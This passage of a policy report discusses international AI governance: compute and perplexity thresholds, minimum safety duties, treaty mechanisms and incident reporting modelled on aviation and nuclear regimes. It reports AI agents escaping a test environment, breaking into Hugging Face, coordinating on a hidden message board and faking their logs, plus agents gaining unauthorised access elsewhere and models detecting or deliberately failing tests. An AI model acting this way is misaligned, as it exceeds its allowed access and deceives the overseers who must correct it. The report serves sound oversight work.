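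The pool of test tasks would be hard to share. Developers can train their models on published tasks, deliberately or not, but if testers keep the tasks secret, other countries have to trust that the test is the same. Tasks about hacking or biological weapons are also sensitive, and rivals may not want to show each other what they consider dangerous.

Agreement on the pass mark is less urgent. Two countries can accept the same laboratory's measurement of pesticide in an apple and still set different legal limits. They could likewise avoid duplicate testing by accepting each other's AI test scores, while each decided how much risk to allow. They would need the same pass mark only if they wanted to accept each other's certificates without looking at the scores.

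Testers can agree and still be wrong, because a system's behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict how it performs in use. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* warned of this in December 2026.

### Keeping the definitions up to date

The OECD revised its first definition of an AI system after four and a half years. That interval is acceptable for a general description, but compute thresholds and tests go out of date much faster.

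The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or member governments object within a few months. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that dozens of models would soon pass the threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The official text still set the threshold at 10²⁵ in late July (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Lack of staff may partly explain the delay. Uuk puts the safety unit of the EU's AI Office at about 40 people.

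California's lawmakers kept control of their definitions. They removed a power for the attorney general to adjust which developers the law covers, and instead told a state agency to recommend changes every year. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Legislature. New York gave its financial regulator broad power to write rules under its frontier AI act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

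Countries would also have to agree on whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take only 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, so a threshold meant to catch that ability, as in a treaty against a particular danger, would have to fall. But the leading developers use more compute each year, so a threshold meant to cover only them would have to rise. The AI Act requires its thresholds to "reflect the state of the art", which points towards raising them. Governments could not leave this choice to a technical committee, because it depends on what they want the threshold for.

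Different bodies could maintain different definitions. The OECD could keep reviewing the meaning of "AI system" every few years, but it would be poorly suited to maintaining the thresholds because China is not a member. A committee that included China could review the thresholds every six months and apply each change only to training runs that had not yet started, so that developers could plan. Government testers would need to replace test tasks more often, probably for each new generation of models.

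The testers might work through the international AI safety monitoring body that Finland and Norway have proposed. According to Uuk, twenty other countries have signed up to it and the EU supports it. Whichever body manages the thresholds would need the power to change them by vote, as ICAO's Council can change aviation standards.

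## What could an international minimum standard require?

Once countries agree on which AI models need special rules, a reasonable minimum standard would require the developers of those models to publish a safety framework, test models before using or releasing them, let outsiders evaluate them, protect the weights from theft, be able to halt a system, and protect staff who report dangers. Rules in Europe, the United States and China already contain much of this, but some of them only require companies to describe what they do.

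### Six duties and who already imposes them

Negotiators could start from five existing sets of rules: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, China's measures on generative AI, and the code of conduct that the G7 adopted in 2023 through its Hiroshima AI Process. The Hiroshima code is voluntary. Signing the EU code is also optional, but the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and signing is the simplest way to show that they comply with the Act.

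In a safety framework, a developer explains which dangers it looks for, how it measures them and what it will do if it finds them. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, follow them and review them every year, and New York will require much the same from January. Kyrychenko and colleagues explain that signatories to the EU code must give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the full framework within five business days of confirming it. The public may get only a summary.

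Before release, companies that have signed the EU code must run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" and estimate how likely and how severe any harm would be. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their own risk assessments, which could be very thin, but doesn't specify any tests. China requires a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion. Under the relevant technical standard, assessors must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The questions are mainly about topics such as banned political content and discrimination, so a model could pass and still be able to help someone make a weapon.

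A model can also do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. California deals with this most directly. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using a model inside the company, and the developer must regularly send summaries of its assessments to the state. The EU code also calls for evaluations during development, although the AI Act generally exempts pre-release testing.

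The EU code has the strictest rules on outside evaluation. Signatories must give several independent evaluators free access to the model and to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and found none. California only requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

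The EU code also requires signatories to protect unreleased weights from theft, including by their own employees, while California requires large developers to explain how they do so. Neither rule affects an open model once its developer has published the weights.

All five sets of rules are weak on halting a system. A signatory of the EU code that finds a model's risk unacceptable must withhold, restrict or recall it, but the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Chinese providers must stop their services from producing illegal content, and regulators can suspend a service. California's legislature passed a bill with a shutdown duty in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. None of the five sets of rules makes a developer prove in a drill how quickly it could shut down a running model. An international standard could add this requirement at little cost.

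California bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, and large developers must offer an anonymous way to report one. But the law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, which could leave out an engineer who finds a problem by chance. EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. New York's AI law has no whistleblower protections, though the state's general labour law protects some employees.

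| | EU code | California | New York | China | Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Full copy to regulator, summary to public if needed | Required | Required | No | Encouraged |
| Tests before internal use | Partly | Company sets its own | Company sets its own | No | Encouraged |
| Tests before release | Required | Company sets its own | Company sets its own | Required for some services, mainly on content | Encouraged |
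| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Official review for some services | Encouraged |
| Protection of weights | Required | Company sets its own measures | Company sets its own measures | General cybersecurity rules | Encouraged |
| Ability to halt | Must withhold or recall if risk is unacceptable | No | No | Must stop illegal output | No |
| Protection for staff | Yes | Yes, for risk staff | Only under general law | No specific rule | No |

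The penalties also differ. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the European maximum is $300 million. A standard that copied the duties but let each country set the penalties could give developers a much stronger reason to comply in some countries than in others.

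All five expect developers to look for risks before release and deal with problems afterwards. If negotiators kept only what the five have in common, the result would look much like the Hiroshima code, with risk assessment but no required tests. The EU code would be a better starting point. The largest American developers sell in Europe and must already comply with the AI Act, so most of the extra cost would fall on developers that don't sell there.

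The US government prefers voluntary rules. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. A binding accord would give the United States a national minimum standard that it could compare with Europe's.

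### What companies have told the OECD

The G7 asked the OECD to find out how companies were applying the Hiroshima code, so the OECD set up a voluntary reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire and the OECD publishes their reports. It published 25 in 2025, including reports from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. A second version of the framework followed in May 2026 and drew 31 reports between June and September, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026).

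The increase doesn't necessarily mean that more frontier developers are taking part. The OECD simplified the questionnaire partly to attract smaller companies, and it now invites reports from organisations that deploy AI as well as those that build it. Thirty-one is also a small number for a framework open to companies worldwide.

Answers to the questionnaire should be easier to compare than in the first version, where companies mostly described their practices in their own words. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with room for explanation, so readers can count how many companies report a practice and see how each carries it out. But a tick for outside testing could mean two days' work by a consultant or two months' work by a government institute, and nobody checks the answers. The questionnaire's seven themes range from risk evaluation to research investment, and none is specifically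 about halting a system or protecting staff.

The reports would help in drafting a minimum standard because they show which practices companies already consider affordable. They can't show whether companies that didn't report follow those practices.

### A floor for extreme risks

In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, launched a report in Geneva proposing a "global compact" on extreme AI risks. Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report, Calls For Global Rules On Frontier AI* lists four such risks: attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation of public opinion, and autonomous systems that people cannot control. The group wants safety testing before release and mandatory reporting of serious incidents within about 72 hours. It suggests extra safety measures for models trained with around 10²⁶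 to 10²⁷ FLOP, the same range Stauffacher proposed for his binding rules.

The think tank says governments broadly agree on these four risks. This is more plausible for cyberattacks and biological weapons than for manipulation, since governments may disagree about what is disinformation and what is political speech. A compact would probably be easier to negotiate if it left manipulation out.

The group's threshold is 10 to 100 times the EU's. This is acceptable for a floor, because Europe could keep its stricter rule.

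### From a floor to a ceiling

An international minimum standard could require good practice in how developers build and release models, without limiting how capable those models are. It could instead cap capability, however careful the developer is. Many proposals combine the two by letting developers exceed the cap once they have met a safety condition.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September 2026 that no lab should keep scaling up at maximum speed, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested a way to measure how far each lab had got. Developers would agree on "common limits" and promise not to cross them until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to current methods of monitoring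 a model's chain of thought.

His main measure, perplexity, comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Testers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability, *p*, that it gave to each token that actually came next. They then calculate:

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better predictions lower both numbers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models have a loss below 0.8. That is equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct token from about 37 per cent to more than 45 per cent. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,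 expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become better at noticing tests and harder to audit.

He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. A week later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued both for building smarter AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point as long as the proposal contains no numbers. If a lab agreed to a specific first limit, it could at least be caught breaking it.

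### Would perplexity work as a limit?

Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it reflects improvements from more efficient training, which makes models better without using more compute. A staff member at METR, an independent AI evaluator, made this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

But different companies' scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. One divides the passage into 1,500 tokens, so its average loss is 0.8. The other divides it into 1,800 shorter tokens, so its average is 0.67. A rule against average losses below 0.7 would ban only the second model. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would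 make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that they could easily adjust for this. For example, dividing total loss by the number of characters would give the two models above the same score.

Choosing the test text is harder. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to Pachocki on 4 December that each lab measures its loss on its own private code, so the scales are not comparable. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reported that he suggested placing outside evaluators inside the labs. They could keep a common test text secret and test every company's models on it.

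Kaplan's other, more serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Labs then improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for good answers. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. If labs could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

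According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's own numbers show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If labs had agreed in 2023 to stop just beyond GPT-4's perplexity score, OpenAI could still have built GPT-5.2. But Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with "other measurements", and the agreement would depend heavily on what those were.

Labs might also cheat. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily worsen a model's score without harming its useful abilities much. Davidmanheim answered that most other measures would be easier to manipulate, though he agreed that a limit on pretraining alone was not enough. Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute or delay deploying new models. He warned that under a limit on finished models, labs would keep discovering better training methods, which someone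 could use all at once when the limit ended or if a rival stole them.

### A treaty with conditions

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would set a compute threshold. Only developers above the threshold would face new requirements, and they could continue as long as they passed audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

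Training-compute thresholds in earlier proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. One proposal would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training runs had already passed that limit by 2024. A ceiling that existing models exceed would be much harder to negotiate, because governments would have to deal with those models as well as future ones.

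Scholefield and colleagues would have auditors examine a company's security and management as well as its models, which is sensible because testing models is unreliable. An auditor can establish that too many employees have access to the weights even if nobody knows exactly what the model can do. The power to pause is the weak point, because a national institute might hesitate to use it against its own country's leading company. The treaty would need to say whether institutes from other countries could overrule that institute.

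### When should a limit end?

A ceiling needs a way to end, or countries that expect large benefits from AI may refuse to sign. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set out criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with withdrawal by a single country.

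Finke imagines that NATO's members and China have capped the compute used to train a model. A good condition for raising the cap would accurately reflect whether AI had become safer, leave countries some control, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. He considers accuracy the most important of these, but it conflicts with ease of verification. For example, a rule that raises the cap after five years is easy to verify, but AI may not have become safer by then. Developers could also spend the last year preparing to scale up.

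A council of experts could judge safety directly, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter. One government might care most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI. The council could instead decide whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, such as proving that an AI system meets certain safety requirements. That would be a clearer standard, provided the problems on the list were the right ones.

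Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. That notice period is shorter than those in about 70 per cent of the 86 agreements he uses for comparison. It might persuade nervous governments to join, but it would also let a member prepare quietly and then leave.

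### Can a standard rely on immature tests?

Critics of minimum standards doubt that regulators can enforce a testing rule when tests are so poor. Small changes in a question's wording can change the result, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

Scholefield and colleagues discuss two replies. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, though one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The first claim holds only if the model did not fail deliberately. Righetti also wants tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts with the steps in making a biological weapon.

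Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Unclear evidence would then count against the developer, but the requirement wouldn't produce better evidence, and regulators who took it literally might never approve anything. For now, a standard could require tests and treat bad results as a reason to act, without treating good results as proof of safety. Three of the six duties, those on weights, halting and staff, don't depend on tests of dangerous abilities.

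### Would a floor hold back better practice?

A company that meets an international standard may see no reason to do more, and its lawyers may advise against promising more. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so if one lab develops a better test, its rivals may eventually have to match it. Governments could also cite an international standard as a reason to block stricter national laws. A treaty can prevent this by stating that members may set stricter rules, as they can in aviation and banking.

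Large companies might also shape the rules to keep out competitors. Safety rules have fixed costs, which fall hardest on small firms. If testing and security cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of its revenue on them, and a company with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent. Exempting smaller companies, as California does, also exempts well-funded start-ups. Public institutes could instead test start-ups' models for free.

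The dispute over tokens shows how much a technical detail can favour the company that proposes it, even unintentionally. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, wants the leading AI companies to agree on limits first and then take the agreement to governments. He is right that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them. But under his plan, the largest companies would choose the measure before governments and smaller firms were involved, so independent evaluators should help choose it from the start.

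### Updating the rules without a new treaty

Fauchet expects any standard to need revision within a year or two. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think compute thresholds may need revision every couple of months. Amending a treaty usually takes years, but governments have found several ways to change the rules without amending the treaty.

| Method | Example | How rules change | Main weakness |
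|---|---|---|---|
| Vote with a right to object | Aviation standards | A council adopts a change, which stands unless most members object | Preparation takes about two years, and countries can opt out |
| Binding adjustment | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Members vote to tighten existing limits, and all must comply about six months later | Covers only chemicals already in the treaty |
| Delegated power | The EU's compute threshold | The Commission changes it unless Parliament or governments object | Officials may not use the power |
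| Agreement between regulators | Basel banking standards | A committee agrees, then each country changes its own rules | Countries adopt changes late or in part |
| Moving reference | "State of the art" in the EU code | The duty rises as practice improves | Companies and regulators can dispute what it means |
| Expiry date | Finke's fixed term | The limit lapses or members replace it | Developers can prepare for the end |

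The Montreal Protocol's method of adjusting limits looks especially useful for AI. Its members normally decide by consensus but can do so by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds even those who voted against it. An AI treaty could list the six duties and let members tighten the details by vote. The duties should rarely need to change, since protecting weights, for example, will make sense for as long as stolen weights are useful, but thresholds and test tasks will need to change much more often.

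Even this method could be too slow in an emergency. If members met once a year and changes took six months to apply, a danger discovered just after a meeting could go unregulated for 18 months. A technical committee could have the power to immediately impose a temporary rule that would expire after the next meeting unless members confirmed it. Governments would be more likely to grant that power over testing methods than over limits on how capable their companies' models can be.

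## How would international incident reporting work?

No minimum standard will prevent every failure. An international reporting system would warn other countries quickly and establish what went wrong, so that other developers could avoid the same failure. The nuclear regime has a treaty on warnings, and aviation has detailed rules on investigations. Authorities in Europe and the United States already require some reports from AI developers, but most are required only after serious harm, and governments have no common system for sharing them.

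### How aviation investigates a crash

Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention sets out how countries investigate air accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, because it controls the site and wreckage. It must promptly notify the airline's home country and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft. Each may send a representative with technical advisers. These experts know how the aircraft should have worked, and their governments can order repairs to other aircraft of the same type. A country whose citizens died may also send an expert, who has fewer rights.

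Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days, so that other airlines can act on the basic facts before anyone knows the cause. The final report should follow within a year if possible. A country that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to say how it will respond, which makes the recommendation harder to ignore.

The investigators' only purpose is to prevent more accidents. Courts and police can separately look for someone to blame, but Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside the investigation. Without that protection, pilots and engineers would have good reason to keep quiet. The investigators must also be independent of the aviation regulator, whose mistakes may have contributed to the crash.

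Countries don't always meet these standards. After the 737 MAX crash of March 2019, Ethiopian investigators published a preliminary report within 25 days, but their final report took almost four years, and American investigators published objections to it. According to IATA, countries had published final reports on fewer than half of the accidents between 2018 and 2022.

The aviation rules would need at least one change to work for AI. An aircraft's wreckage is at the crash site, but most of the evidence about an AI failure is on the developer's computers, often in another country. The victim's country could still lead the investigation if the developer's country had to secure and share the records.

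### Learning from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send about 100,000 reports of mistakes and near misses a year. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. Staff remove identifying details before adding reports to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

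Voluntary reports can reveal a danger but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public.

### The nuclear alarm

The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours after the Chernobyl explosion on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station set off radiation alarms, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Under a convention adopted in September 1986, a country must notify, directly or through the IAEA, any other country that a radioactive release could affect. It must immediately give the time, place and nature of the accident and add details later, because neighbours may have to act before anyone understands the cause. The duty applies as soon as a dangerous release across a border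 is likely, so a government can't wait for proof of harm. Countries may report accidents with nuclear weapons but don't have to.

Each member of the convention also names a contact point that is always available. AI has no equivalent. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that when OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its own investigation. The following month, at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, governments asked OpenAI and Anthropic to report faster, according to *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026).

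The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced a seven-level scale in 1990 to tell the public how serious a nuclear event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated level 7. The scale also covers safety failures that harmed nobody, such as a 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain, but these are rated no higher than level 3. This lets officials publicise a near miss without making it sound like a disaster.

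Early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4, then at level 5, and raised it to level 7 a month after the accident. Governments should therefore issue AI warnings without waiting to agree on a rating. An AI scale would also be harder to design, because radiation has a unit of dose but there is no common unit for stolen records and psychological harm.

### Incidents and hazards

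In 2024, the OECD defined an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, human rights and other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't, the OECD calls it an AI hazard, a category that would normally include near misses.

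*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that there was still no consensus definition of an incident in July 2025. Two countries with the same events in a year could therefore report very different numbers of incidents.

The EU's AI Act lists similar harms but generally sets a higher threshold. For example, the OECD includes any disruption of critical infrastructure, while the act includes only disruption that is "serious and irreversible". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that many of the act's terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission says it wants its approach to match the OECD's common reporting framework, a shared list of details to record about each incident. Using the same list would let countries exchange reports even if they kept different thresholds for requiring them.

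### What developers must report now

The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. The AI Act has one duty for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select staff, and another for the most advanced general-purpose models.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm or infrastructure disruption, breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 to 15 days | National authority, or the EU's AI Office in some cases | No | Applies since August 2026, but the main high-risk requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
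| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Same | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | No | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, 5 for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office | Only as background to a serious incident | In use, optional to sign |
| California | Catastrophic harm, injury from stolen weights or loss of control, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | Only deception can count without injury | In force since January 2026 |
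| New York | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State financial regulator | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes the delay to Europe's high-risk requirements. Until those requirements apply, the reporting duty for high-risk systems may have little practical effect. Illinois will also have a 72-hour reporting rule from January. Fischer and Presta say that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the American definition of a reportable incident by the end of November. New York's legislature had originally passed a broader definition, which covered some events that were only evidence of an increased risk.

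Regulators may also learn little from the reports they do receive. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a report in California must give the date and nature of the incident and whether it was associated with a frontier model. These details would not explain what caused the incident. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although officials can share them with the federal government.

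The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It relied on public information, so it could have missed confidential arrangements.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. METR, an independent AI evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

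OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and notified the EU's AI Office. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This is largely because the law treats harm as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property, and counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Fischer and Presta say the attack caused no deaths, injuries or serious harm to property.

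Deceiving the developer can count as a reportable incident even if no one is injured, and faked logs look like deception. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to judge. METR published its findings 16 days after Snow spoke, so he may not have considered the faked logs in his answer.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify the EU. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta say the act's definition of a serious incident arguably wouldn't cover it, and that the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents only in non-binding guidance. The exemption for testing before release adds to the doubt. Under the OECD's definitions, the break-in was at least a hazard, and it was an incident if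 unauthorised access counts as harm to property or a breach of legal rights.

The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report. It sent formal questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office had sent its first such requests to AI developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European rules therefore worked better than California's, because an authority at least received a notification and could ask for more.

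METR's investigation depended on OpenAI's permission, and the agents had falsified some of the records. GovAI says the limited scope of the voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered. For example, a study of the agents' behaviour could not settle whether OpenAI's managers had been careless, and METR had no legal power to make them give evidence.

A court may now have to decide that. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents, but it is a slow way for other developers to learn what to fix.

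### GovAI's remedies

In September, GovAI proposed seven changes to the rules in the EU and American states:

1. Developers would have to report near misses.
2. The rules would cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Developers would need more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source.
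5. The rules would specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Regulators would try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.
7. Developers would have to plan repairs, regulators would check that they made them, and the whole industry would learn the lessons.

The first two changes would remove most of the doubt about cases like Hugging Face. The 2025 paper *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* shows why the second change is necessary. It recommends a mandatory system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but only for incidents after deployment, so the system would not cover the escape of OpenAI's agents during an internal test.

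Better records are also important. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires companies to keep some logs for at least six months but doesn't specify what the logs must contain about an agent's tools or memory. A slow attack could go unnoticed for more than six months. Developers would need to store the logs where their agents couldn't alter them.

GovAI's proposals resemble aviation's rules in several ways, including independent investigations and follow-up on repairs. But the proposals concern the laws of individual states and the EU. An international agreement would have to add the right of affected countries to take part in each other's investigations.

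### Deciding which incidents need an alert

Countries would need to sort incident reports before sharing them, because nobody could read every report from every country. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) proposes eight criteria for doing so. Officials first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is within the system's scope. Three kinds of event then trigger an immediate international response, even without confirmed harm: AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. The idea comes from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox.

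For other events, officials check whether earlier incidents had the same cause, how severe the harm is, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it is irreversible. They also check whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that affects other systems or countries. They then "escalate" the incident for international coordination, send an "alert" to share information or offer help, or discard the incident.

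Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. One of the last three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which suggests that the criteria could overlook some serious near misses. The Hugging Face incident, which was not among the ten, looks like a loss of control, which should trigger escalation. But one of the tested cases, in which an agent pursued its own strategy, led only to an alert. Officials would need worked examples to apply the criteria consistently.

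The tests also revealed problems in existing laws, which mostly treat incidents one at a time. At the peak, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, created about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual deepfakes an hour. One image might be a moderate harm, but a day at that rate would produce about 160,000. EU rules already require banks to combine computer failures that have the same cause.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their problems. A permanent alert would be useless, and Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies instead measure the normal level of such harms and report abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud. This would also catch an update that did a little harm to many people.

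### Singapore's pilot

Wong's proposed pilot is less ambitious than an escalation system, but he presented it directly to other governments at a meeting. AsiaOne reported that the meeting included 22 countries and the European Commission. Wong said knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments also see serious failures when they use the models. Participants in the pilot would collect reports from these users, including reports of near misses that fall below existing legal thresholds.

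Once countries had agreed on incident categories, they would explore secure ways to exchange reports. EconoTimes reported that Wong, in remarks published by his office, said these exchanges should respect security and commercial sensitivities. Small groups of interested countries would develop the practical tools. They would consider a wider framework only after testing the process. The hosts' joint statement did not say that the meeting had accepted the pilot.

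Including users is a good idea because a hospital, for example, may notice a fault that the developer can't see. But the hospital usually can't tell whether the fault came from the model, another company's software or its own settings. The pilot would therefore need a way to get answers from developers, and a voluntary scheme can't compel them to respond. The pilot could still show whether governments can agree on incident categories and handle each other's reports securely, which they would need to know before negotiating a treaty.

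### From a water company to a published lesson

Suppose a developer in Norvia, the imaginary country from the aviation example, sells an AI agent that schedules repairs. On a Monday morning, an engineer at a water company in neighbouring Ostria finds that the agent has gained access to the pump controls. It hasn't changed anything, but it was never supposed to have access. She disconnects it, preserves the logs and calls Ostria's national contact point. Nobody has been harmed, so most current laws would not clearly require a report.

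By evening, officials have recorded the agent's version and classified the event as unauthorised access to critical infrastructure, with no harm and an unknown cause. They call Norvia's contact point and alert the other members. In the alert, they explain how to check for the problem and recommend cutting off the agent's access to physical equipment, but leave out the water company's name and the weakness the agent exploited.

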